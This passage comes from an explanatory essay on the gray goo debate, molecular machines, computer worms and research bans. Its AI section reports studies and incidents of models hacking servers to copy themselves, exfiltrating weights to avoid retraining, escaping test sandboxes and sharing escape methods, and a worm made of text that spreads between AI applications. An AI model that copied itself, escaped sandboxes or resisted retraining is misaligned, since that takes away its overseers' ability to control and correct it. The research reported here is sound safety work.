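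Freitas's reassurance depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might waste only a thousandth as much, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still take in about 38 megajoules for every kilogram of carbon they fix. This comparison is a good reason to expect early machines to give off a lot of heat, but it does not show that later ones must do so.

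The case Freitas called "gray dust" leaves the least time to respond. The machines would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. He calculated that they would dim the sun by a detectable 1 percent after 1.85 days and blot it out about three and a half hours later, at 2.0 days. Sensitive dust counters might give an earlier warning. To clear the air, he proposed flying robots that carried fine nets and could not copy themselves, launched from a million sites with 88 kilograms of robots at each. Someone would have to build and store the robots beforehand, using technology as advanced as the dust.

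Such dust may be impossible to make. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air contains little else that the machines could use. A month after the paper appeared, the programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, called this "pretty questionable", since most of the larger designs for nanomachines included other elements.

Freitas also disagreed with Drexler about the likelihood of an accident. He thought a machine able to eat all kinds of living matter would take long, deliberate work to build and was very unlikely to appear by mistake. In the near term he worried more about simple machines that could live on one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. Traffic would carry them from road to road, and he estimated that the world's roads contained about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt.

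Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, was struck by the length and complexity of these calculations. He observed on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, that they described how to recognise and stop runaway machines but did not establish whether anyone could build them. Freitas had assumed that such machines were possible in order to study the consequences.

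Joy did not accept the proposed defences. According to *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006), Joy responded to Freitas in late 2000 that a shield against ecophagy seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Late that year, the magazine *The Sciences* printed letters about Freitas's article on medical nanorobots, together with his reply. The letter writers in *Say Ah!* (Joy, Seeman and colleagues, 2000) included Joy and Nadrian Seeman, the chemist who founded DNA nanotechnology.

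Freitas had already answered part of this objection by preferring defensive robots that could not reproduce, and so could not multiply out of control even if they malfunctioned. But the dragnet alone would need about 4 × 10²² of them, and someone would have to control them and make sure they attacked only the right targets.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Many scientists thought the whole discussion premature. Joy had cited the discovery that a short chain of amino acids can help make copies of itself as a sign that self-replication might be easier than people had supposed. In *Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?* (Service, 2000), the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block said that a complex machine was a different matter, and that nobody had "a clue how to build a nanoassembler". Viola Vogel of the University of Washington pointed out that viruses are nanoscale but can reproduce only by using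 the machinery of a living cell. Cells can copy themselves, but they are much larger.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, went further and said that an assembler was impossible. An atom that forms a bond in a chemical reaction also disturbs its neighbours, so Smalley estimated that an assembler would have to control at least ten atoms at once, with a separate finger for each. He argued that there would be no room for these fingers, because they would themselves consist of atoms and a nanometre is only about as wide as eight oxygen atoms. This is known as the "fat fingers" problem. His other objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off when the machine needs to release it.

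Smalley took the argument to a wider audience in Scientific American with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). He opened by asking how soon such robots would arrive and answered "never". Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal that September. In 2003 Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and Chemical and Engineering News arranged for them to continue the debate. Baum (2003) introduced the four letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

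Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. An assembler, he argued, would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and the other atoms in the molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to one another. Like an enzyme or a ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins), it would not need a finger for every atom.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what Drexler's machines could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines did not use water, they would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

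Drexler answered by describing a factory in which computer-controlled conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment and keep apart any that might react in the wrong way. He thought that for well-chosen molecules each step could be as reliable as a switch in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, much as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He expected the reactions that worked to make "a very, very short list".

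Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs did not include them. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. Smalley's doubt about how many reactions would work was much harder to dismiss. Drexler had calculations to support his view, but only experiments could show the number and how often the reactions would go wrong.

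Some of those experiments have succeeded on a small scale. In 2003 a team at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope, an instrument that probes a surface with a very fine point, to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force. This showed that a machine can move a chosen atom without Smalley's ten fingers. But researchers have used this method to make simple patterns on flat surfaces, at a pace far slower than a million atoms per second, and the microscope is vastly larger than anything it builds.

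Smalley had campaigned for the American government's nanotechnology programme and feared that talk of disaster would turn the public against it. In his last letter to Drexler, he said he had read the best 30 essays from a competition among Houston schoolchildren, and that nearly half the writers believed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Drexler thought that declaring the machines impossible would leave the United States unprepared if another country built them.

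Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published one in 2006. The council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing systems would be, and it recommended experiments. The review did not settle the dispute between Smalley, who had called the machines impossible, and Drexler, who had called their physical principles well established.

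### Factories in place of free-living replicators

By the time of these letters, Drexler no longer presented the free-floating assembler as the goal. He told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Foresight Institute described a desktop version that would join small parts into larger ones in stages to build something like a laptop computer in hours or days.

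Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed this into an argument about safety in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004). In the extracts that Freitas reprints, they argue that self-replicating machines are unnecessary because a factory can make the parts for another factory. The number of factories could still double, so manufacturers would keep the benefit of exponential growth. But each factory would stay where its owner put it and would need a supply of prepared chemicals. The tiny machines inside would stop working if removed, like a robot arm unbolted from a car plant.

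Phoenix and Drexler conceded that somebody could build a free-living replicator, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. They treated gray goo as a form of misuse, whereas the older debate had treated it as an accident. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make and would attract more money. The BBC reported their paper under the headline "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'".

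A factory is unlikely to start replicating out of control through a laboratory accident, because a manufacturer would first have to add several difficult and useless features to it. But someone might add them deliberately, to make a weapon or for the challenge. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology compared such people to the hobbyists who release computer viruses. It considered gray goo nearly worthless to armies and companies, but possibly useful for blackmail.

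Physics might also rule out gray goo, the free-living version, while still allowing factories to work. In 2006 Freitas proposed a small study of this possibility, which he called "thermal censorship". The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, published the proposal with a budget of $30,000. Freitas suspected that the first steps of building in diamond, in which a tool places a few atoms at a time, might be reliable only at low temperatures. A factory could refrigerate the part where these steps take place, but a microscopic machine in a warm meadow would have great difficulty doing so.

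The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology after newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make self-replicating nanomachines, and little interest among scientists or companies in trying. It gave far more attention to manufactured nanoparticles, which were already sold in sunscreens and might harm people who inhaled them. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat these particles as hazardous and avoid releasing them until researchers knew more.

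### Joy's two forecasts

Joy wrote that molecular electronics should mature quickly and become "enormously lucrative within this decade". He also thought the "enabling breakthrough" to assemblers was quite likely to come within 20 years.

The first forecast failed. Research on molecular circuits was among the most celebrated of 2001, but the field suffered the next year when an investigation found that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs had fabricated data, including results on molecular transistors. Researchers have since measured currents through many kinds of single molecules, yet no large industry makes circuits from them. The organic displays in many phones are a large business, but they use thin films containing enormous numbers of molecules, a different technology from the one Joy described.

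Joy's second forecast is harder to judge because he predicted a breakthrough that would lead to assemblers without saying what it would be. If he meant that people would know how to build one by 2020, he was wrong. As of late 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Work towards one continues on a small scale, and Freitas now describes himself as chief executive of Nanofactory Corporation.

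Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for research on nanotechnology in general. Those profits never came, which also weakens the case for his forecast of self-replicating machines. Even with that money, researchers would have had to design a machine that can build another machine, which is much harder than making a molecule that switches a current.

### What molecular machines can do in 2026

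Chemists have meanwhile made simpler molecular machines. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with parts that can be made to slide or rotate. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester built one that works a little like a ribosome. A ring moves along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. This takes many hours, while a ribosome does the same job in a fraction of a second. The machine can also make only the sequence already laid out on its thread.

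DNA has proved a more versatile material. Since 2006 researchers have used a method called DNA origami, in which some 200 short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across. They have made boxes that open in the presence of a particular molecule, motors that turn, and walkers that collect tiny gold particles from stations along a track. Most of these devices remain in laboratories, where researchers are testing them as sensors and drug carriers.

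Smalley had insisted that an assembler would need something much like an enzyme at the end of its arm, and chemists can now begin to design such tools to specification. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported computer-designed enzymes with structures unlike those of natural enzymes that do the same job. The new enzymes still work in water, as Smalley said they would have to, and each carries out a particular reaction.

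Some DNA structures can copy themselves. In 2017, Seeman, Paul Chaikin and their colleagues at New York University made small DNA rafts whose number roughly doubled in each round of copying. In 2023, members of the same team reported a DNA robot that can copy itself by picking up pieces and holding them in position while ultraviolet light welds them together. The researchers must supply the DNA pieces and change the temperature and light for each round, so the copying stops when they stop. These replicators are close to the one in Drexler's bottle, but they are far slower and simpler, and they cannot obtain their own materials outside it.

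## Self-copying programs, from computer viruses to AI agents

Self-copying programs were almost 30 years old when Joy published his essay. A computer virus attaches itself to a file or program and spreads when people share it, while a worm copies itself across a network. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one of the first worms to spread widely. It attacked Sun workstations and other machines running Berkeley Unix, systems that Joy had helped to build. Morris had tried to limit the copying, but too weakly, and copies piled up on each machine until it slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet.

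### Joy's contrast and Kurzweil's test case

Joy had considered self-copying programs a nuisance that at worst "disables a machine or takes down a network or network service". He feared replicators that could do physical damage instead.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, saw computer viruses as a reason for some confidence. In arguing against giving up whole fields of research, he used them as a test of how people cope with a new self-replicator. Early warnings had suggested that viruses might destroy the networks they infected, but he wrote that an "immune system" had developed in response and that the damage was "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and networks. He gave no data or calculation for this figure.

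Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and he argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to release them and defenders are fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected the response to a lethal replicator to be "vastly more intense".

### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

On 4 May 2000, seven weeks after Joy's essay went on sale, office workers began receiving an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment that looked like a letter. Opening the attachment ran a short program that overwrote pictures and other files, then mailed itself to everyone in the user's Microsoft Outlook address book. If each copy went to 50 people and only one in ten opened it, every infection would cause five more, and the tenth round alone would infect almost ten million machines. Estimates of the real total run to tens of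 millions. The Pentagon and the British Parliament shut down their email systems to stop the spread.

Investigators traced the worm to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. He later said he had wanted to steal passwords because he could not afford internet access. Prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. One person with a home computer had disrupted governments on several continents. Joy had predicted that individuals could use the newer technologies to cause disruption this widespread, but the worm did the kind of harm he had called a nuisance.

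The ILOVEYOU worm is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim, published five months later, that the damage from such attacks was "much less" than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that ILOVEYOU cost $8.75 billion and that all such attacks in 2000 cost $17.1 billion. If $17.1 billion were a tenth of one percent of the benefit, computers and networks would have been worth $17.1 trillion that year, or about half of world output. Kurzweil's claim would require an even larger benefit.

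The damage estimate may well be too high, because it consists largely of lost working time, and someone who cannot read email for a day can usually do something else. If the true cost was a tenth as large, the benefit would only have to exceed $1.7 trillion, which is plausible, so Kurzweil's percentage was a guess that could have been right. His broader point is easier to defend, since hardly anyone gave up email because of the worm.

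### NotPetya, June 2017

The NotPetya worm began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Once inside a company's network, it spread without anyone opening anything and scrambled the contents of each computer. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

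The Danish shipping company Maersk, which then carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade, had an office in Ukraine. Within hours its computers were failing around the world. Lorries queued outside port terminals because the gate systems and staff had no record of where each container belonged. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug company Merck interrupted production and borrowed doses of its own HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile. A Cadbury chocolate factory in Tasmania also stopped. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

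In 2017 NotPetya disabled machines and took down networks, which was all Joy had said a worm could do. But ports and factories could not work without those machines by then, so as the worm copied itself from one computer to the next, it also stopped ships. Joy's distinction between a network nuisance and physical damage no longer held. A faulty update can also stop physical work without any malicious code, though it does not copy itself to other computers.

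NotPetya also exposed a weakness in the "immune system". Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw it used in March, and the WannaCry worm had used the same flaw in May, so companies had been warned twice. But the patch did not fully protect computers, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones. Maersk lost every connected copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. It recovered the directory from a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived.

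The ten billion dollars in damage was still little more than 0.01 percent of world output in 2017, so Kurzweil's ratio holds. But the ratio is an average, which makes it a poor guide to the worst case. NotPetya also does not support his hope that a more intense response would contain a lethal replicator. The worm did most of its damage before defenders understood what it was, and Maersk could then recover by reinstalling its computers, a remedy that does not exist for the victims of a disease.

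### What an AI model needs in order to copy itself

A worm is small and runs on whatever processor the infected computer has. The ILOVEYOU worm was about 10 kilobytes. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. A working copy also needs software to run the weights and a "harness", the program that lets the model use tools and act on the results. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 12 million times as much as ILOVEYOU.

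A worm's author pays nothing for each new infection, but these AI models need specialised processors to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues ran the larger model on two high-end graphics processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, needed one older processor at $1 to $2 an hour. At those prices, a copy of the smaller model would cost $24 to $48 a day, and a thousand copies would cost at least $24,000 a day.

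An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) could try to earn the money to rent servers. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), its income would have to cover computing, storage and payment fees, and it could reproduce only after saving enough to set up another copy. It could instead break into other people's servers and use them for free, but it would need servers with suitable processors, and there are far fewer of those than there were office computers with Outlook.

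### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in April 2025 to measure these abilities separately. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing a working copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families, and AISI tested five leading models on them. One task required the model to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another required it to pass the identity checks used by financial services.

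Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when tested on the hardest version of each. Models could rent servers and copy weights past simple security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running for long periods.

The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50 percent when *p* is only about 7 percent. Outside a test, an agent might get ten chances to rent a server, but perhaps only one to steal model weights before somebody noticed.

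AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows how quickly scores rose on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models passed 60 percent by the summer of 2025. By then, the best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage in order. With a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would succeed about 13 percent of the time.

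### The complete sequence in 2026

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told each AI model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI system there, as one continuous task. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions.

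| Model | Attempts | Success, all attempts | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 27% | 33% |

The paper's headline figures exclude runs in which a model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it more than doubles the result for GPT-5.4. The 81 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it could install another company's model, so it is not evidence that Claude could copy itself.

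The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared all three servers and set up the route from one to the next. Each server had a single weakness and none of the usual defences.

The number of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down. In the later rounds of a separate test, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent and then 6 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. At 6 percent, a copy would need about 17 such attempts to produce one successor. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts at that pace would take between 8 and 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a figure of ten days for how long companies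 typically take to detect an intruder, which suggests that time would not be the main limit. They think the most likely bottleneck is finding enough servers that have the right processors and are easy to break into. Smaller models would make suitable servers easier to find, and Qwen3.6-27B can already run on a powerful home computer.

In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a more cautious verdict in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rating the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They had compared RepliBench with a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, whose results pointed in the opposite direction. In Pan's experiment, an older Qwen model copied itself in 70 percent of trials, but the researchers had given it direct access to the destination. The review covered models only up to mid-2025, so it did not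 include the Palisade test. That test is good evidence that models can complete the sequence against easy targets, but it does not show whether they could find real targets and survive on them.

The two leading American companies had meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

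### Whether models would copy themselves unprompted

In the Palisade experiments, a person asked the model to copy itself. Criminals or governments could misuse a model the same way, even if it had no tendency to replicate on its own. An accident of the kind Joy feared would require that tendency, and the evidence for it comes from contrived situations. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. Uuk and colleagues caution that such scenarios make the threat to the model so obvious that the model may be playing a role.

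Researchers have also tested models under more ordinary pressures. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they had to keep a service running and had access to a group of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests.

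Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that agents had reached the internet from supposedly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said that none of its models had copied itself out, and OpenAI's account describes no self-copying.

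Methods did spread among OpenAI's agents, however. Agents that found a way onto the internet posted it on an improvised message board, where other agents saw it and used it. Joy had traced runaway replication in networks to "the sending and receiving of messages", and here messages changed what their recipients did, although the model weights stayed where they were.

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a worm made of text, which passed from one AI application to another by causing each to send it on. Like a biological virus, such a worm uses its host's machinery. It needs no graphics processors of its own and no 119-gigabyte transfer, because the applications it reaches already have a model to run it.

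## Giving up dangerous research: the proposal, the objections and later attempts

### What Joy asked for

Joy called for scientists to relinquish dangerous knowledge but never listed the subjects they should give up. He wrote of technologies that were "too dangerous" in one passage and of "certain GNR technologies" in another, so he may have meant a few lines of research or several whole fields. Many critics assumed he meant whole fields. Kurzweil thought he wanted to halt "broad fields such as nanotechnology".

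Joy was more definite about enforcement. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", because companies all over the world would be doing the research. Inspectors would have to search computer networks as well as laboratories. Joy expected companies to fear for their trade secrets and people to strongly resist the loss of privacy. He suggested offering companies new protection for intellectual property in return for openness. He said that checking is harder when forbidden work is hard to tell apart from legitimate work, and he admitted that GNR research does not divide clearly into military and commercial uses.

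Joy therefore relied on scientists as well as inspectors. Scientists would take the oath he proposed and report colleagues who broke it, "even at high personal cost". He was answering an appeal by Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist who had asked all scientists, 50 years after Hiroshima, to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy was hopeful because President Richard Nixon had decided in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme without waiting for any other country. He explained the decision as self-interest, since biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so the United States would be safer if it never did the work. He hoped that such successes would build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". He also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study the question. Leslie Berlowitz, the academy's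 executive officer, promised long-term studies in a letter that appeared in *Rants & Raves*, Wired's selection of replies to the essay.

### Secret laboratories

Kurzweil objected that a broad ban would drive research underground, where nobody would regulate it and terrorists might end up with all the expertise. John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told *Wired* that a ban would leave everyone else unprepared when a secret laboratory made a breakthrough. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More put the chance of a worldwide agreement at practically zero. He thought a partial agreement would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to irresponsible ones. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster so that they could defend themselves.

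The best reply is that a ban that drives work underground may still slow it down, and defenders can use the time. A hidden laboratory cannot recruit openly or ask outsiders for help, and if open research stops, it has fewer published results to copy. Kurzweil accepted this reasoning for the narrower bans he favoured, telling Wired that they would not solve the problem but would give people longer to develop defences. His objection applies to narrower bans too, since someone who ignores a ban on a field will also ignore a ban on a design, and More conceded that less cautious developers would do so.

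How much a research ban would weaken defenders depends on what they need to know. A programmer usually has to find a software flaw before fixing it, so a ban on looking for flaws would leave everyone exposed. But defenders could use satellites to look for unexplained heat from gray goo without ever building any.

### Policing a ban

Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubited that people would give up advanced technology unless a disaster came first. He told Wired that the only way to delay it seriously was "an intrusive totalitarian solution". Gilmore imagined a worldwide police state that hunted down researchers and was about as ineffective as the war on drugs. Max More gave authoritarian control as a third reason to reject relinquishment, after its impracticality and the harm it would do to people, but left the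 argument for another essay.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was wary of any relinquishment that needed "nonrelinquished enforcement". If the police need a forbidden technology to catch the people who use it, the technology has not been given up, and only the police have it.

The amount of policing needed depends on what the police have to watch. Finding everyone who studies a forbidden idea would require the state that Gilmore described, but inspecting the sellers of a specialised product would not. For example, a group of companies that make DNA to order has screened customers and orders for signs of danger since 2009, and most biologists hardly notice. Kurzweil's programme also included regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so he and Joy both expected people to lose some privacy. Joy's proposal would have reduced privacy more because he wanted to inspect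 more kinds of work.

### Cures and weapons from the same research

Kurzweil quoted an unnamed "observer" who wrote that society could not get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good ones. The observer's example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, repeating the surprise that had unsettled Joy in Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers could not be separated, but thought the benefits were much greater. Kaczynski wanted to give up the whole system, but Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled.

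More compared Joy's reasoning to the wager of Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God costs little and might win eternal life. The comparison is easier to follow in symbols. Let *p* be the risk of extinction without a ban, *q* the risk with one, *L* the loss if extinction happens, and *C* the cost of the ban in lost cures and prosperity. The ban is worth having if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*

Joy's case depends on *L* being enormous. In reply, More argued that *C* is large too, because billions of people are ill or hungry, and that a partial ban would make *q* greater than *p*. The left side would then be negative, and a larger *L* would make the ban look worse. Neither had evidence about whether *q* would exceed *p*. More also said that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds, because he considered mere survival an inadequate goal, and no estimate of risk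 could settle that disagreement about values.

Kaczynski's point that good and bad technologies are entangled is convincing for whole fields but weaker for particular products. Medicine could not continue without chemistry, but it does not need self-replicating machines that eat leaves. Kurzweil must have agreed, since he wanted to ban such machines.

### Judging a technology in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could decide what to give up. In extracts included in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people cannot answer that after decades of driving, he argued, they have no hope of judging inventions that do not exist yet. He wanted to wait and see whether the dangers were "supported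 by more than our imagination".

Kurzweil thought this was beside the point, although he also opposed Joy's remedy. In a later exchange of letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that people can see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating pathogen without foreseeing every use of biotechnology. Dertouzos answered that technology is like an axe, which can be used to build a house or kill an enemy. He expected the ratio of good to evil uses to match the ratio of good to evil people, which he thought had stayed fairly constant.

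An axe is a poor model of a replicator because it can harm only the people within its owner's reach. If one owner in a million is a murderer, a million axes might lead to one attack. But if one laboratory in a million releases a contagious disease, the number of victims depends on how far the disease spreads, so a constant ratio of good to evil people is little comfort.

Dertouzos made a stronger argument about forecasts. A ban on nanotechnology in 2000 might have stopped the work on DNA drug carriers without preventing any gray goo. His objection is therefore strong against giving up a whole field because of what it might produce, but much weaker against refusing to build a particular thing whose danger people can already describe.

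### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil called his alternative "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up specific dangerous designs while the wider field continues. One of his two examples was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not develop machines that can replicate in a natural environment. The guideline would still allow a replicator that ran on chemicals in a factory. A similar idea of Drexler's, which More mentioned, was to design nanomachines that soon stop working unless someone supplies an ingredient that is rare in nature.

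The second example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. Drexler's original assembler read its instructions from a tape, so every copy could make more copies wherever it went. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" replaces the tape with a central computer that transmits the instructions, which the machines carry out as they arrive. A machine cannot make another copy if it drifts out of range or the operator switches off the central computer.

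Each rule removes an ability that gray goo would need. Under the Foresight guideline, a machine could not fuel itself outdoors, and under the broadcast architecture, it would carry no blueprint. Either safeguard would make an accident much less likely, but someone building a weapon could leave it out. An attacker who took over the broadcast architecture's central computer could also send instructions to every machine that received its signals.

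Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because living things carry their own genetic code. He hoped that nanotechnology might one day replace the DNA inside cells with codes from a server. Until then, his safest design applies only to machines that nobody can build. The Foresight guideline has been easy to follow because nobody has yet built a dangerous replicator.

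### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They may still study germs for medicine and defence.

Joy wanted to extend the inspection system of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention provided for no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. Joy had foreseen that trade secrets would be an obstacle, but not that they would help defeat inspections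 even for biological weapons.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines, did much of the work, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Joy's essay, published in 2000, does not mention the programme.

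Kurzweil and Gilmore had predicted this kind of secrecy, though they had pictured terrorists and hidden laboratories rather than a government that had signed the ban. The programme also complicates the objection about police states, because here a police state protected the forbidden work from investigation by journalists, courts and opposition parties. Pasechnik was the sort of whistleblower Joy had wanted, but he came forward about 15 years after the programme expanded and had to leave his country to do it.

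The American record is more encouraging. The United States destroyed its biological weapons and never resumed the old programme. But the decision was fairly easy, because the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and many officers considered germs too slow and unpredictable to be useful in war. It is therefore weak evidence that a country would give up a technology it badly wanted.

### Freeman Dyson and the Asilomar meeting

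The physicist Freeman Dyson told Wired that the real dangers to human existence came from biotechnology, not nanotechnology. He expected any self-reproducing robot to use designs that biologists were discovering, because these were much more powerful and flexible. The self-copying DNA structures of recent years support his prediction.

Dyson also thought that biologists had behaved far more responsibly than physicists had 30 years earlier, and he cited their moratorium on some DNA research. He dated it to 1975 and 1976, but it began in July 1974. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. Scientists around the world complied.

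In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to keep postponing the riskiest experiments and to resume most of the other work, with stricter rules for experiments that might be more dangerous. Some experiments would require sealed laboratories, and others would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The Foresight guideline of a quarter of a century later resembles the second safeguard. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the experiments caused no harm.

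Larry Smarr, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wanted a similar meeting on the technologies Joy had warned about. He conceded that the odds of a disaster in the 1970s had been very remote and that containment had been expensive, but he thought the benefit was public confidence, which had allowed the field to flourish. If he was right about the odds, the absence of a disaster does not show that the rules prevented one.

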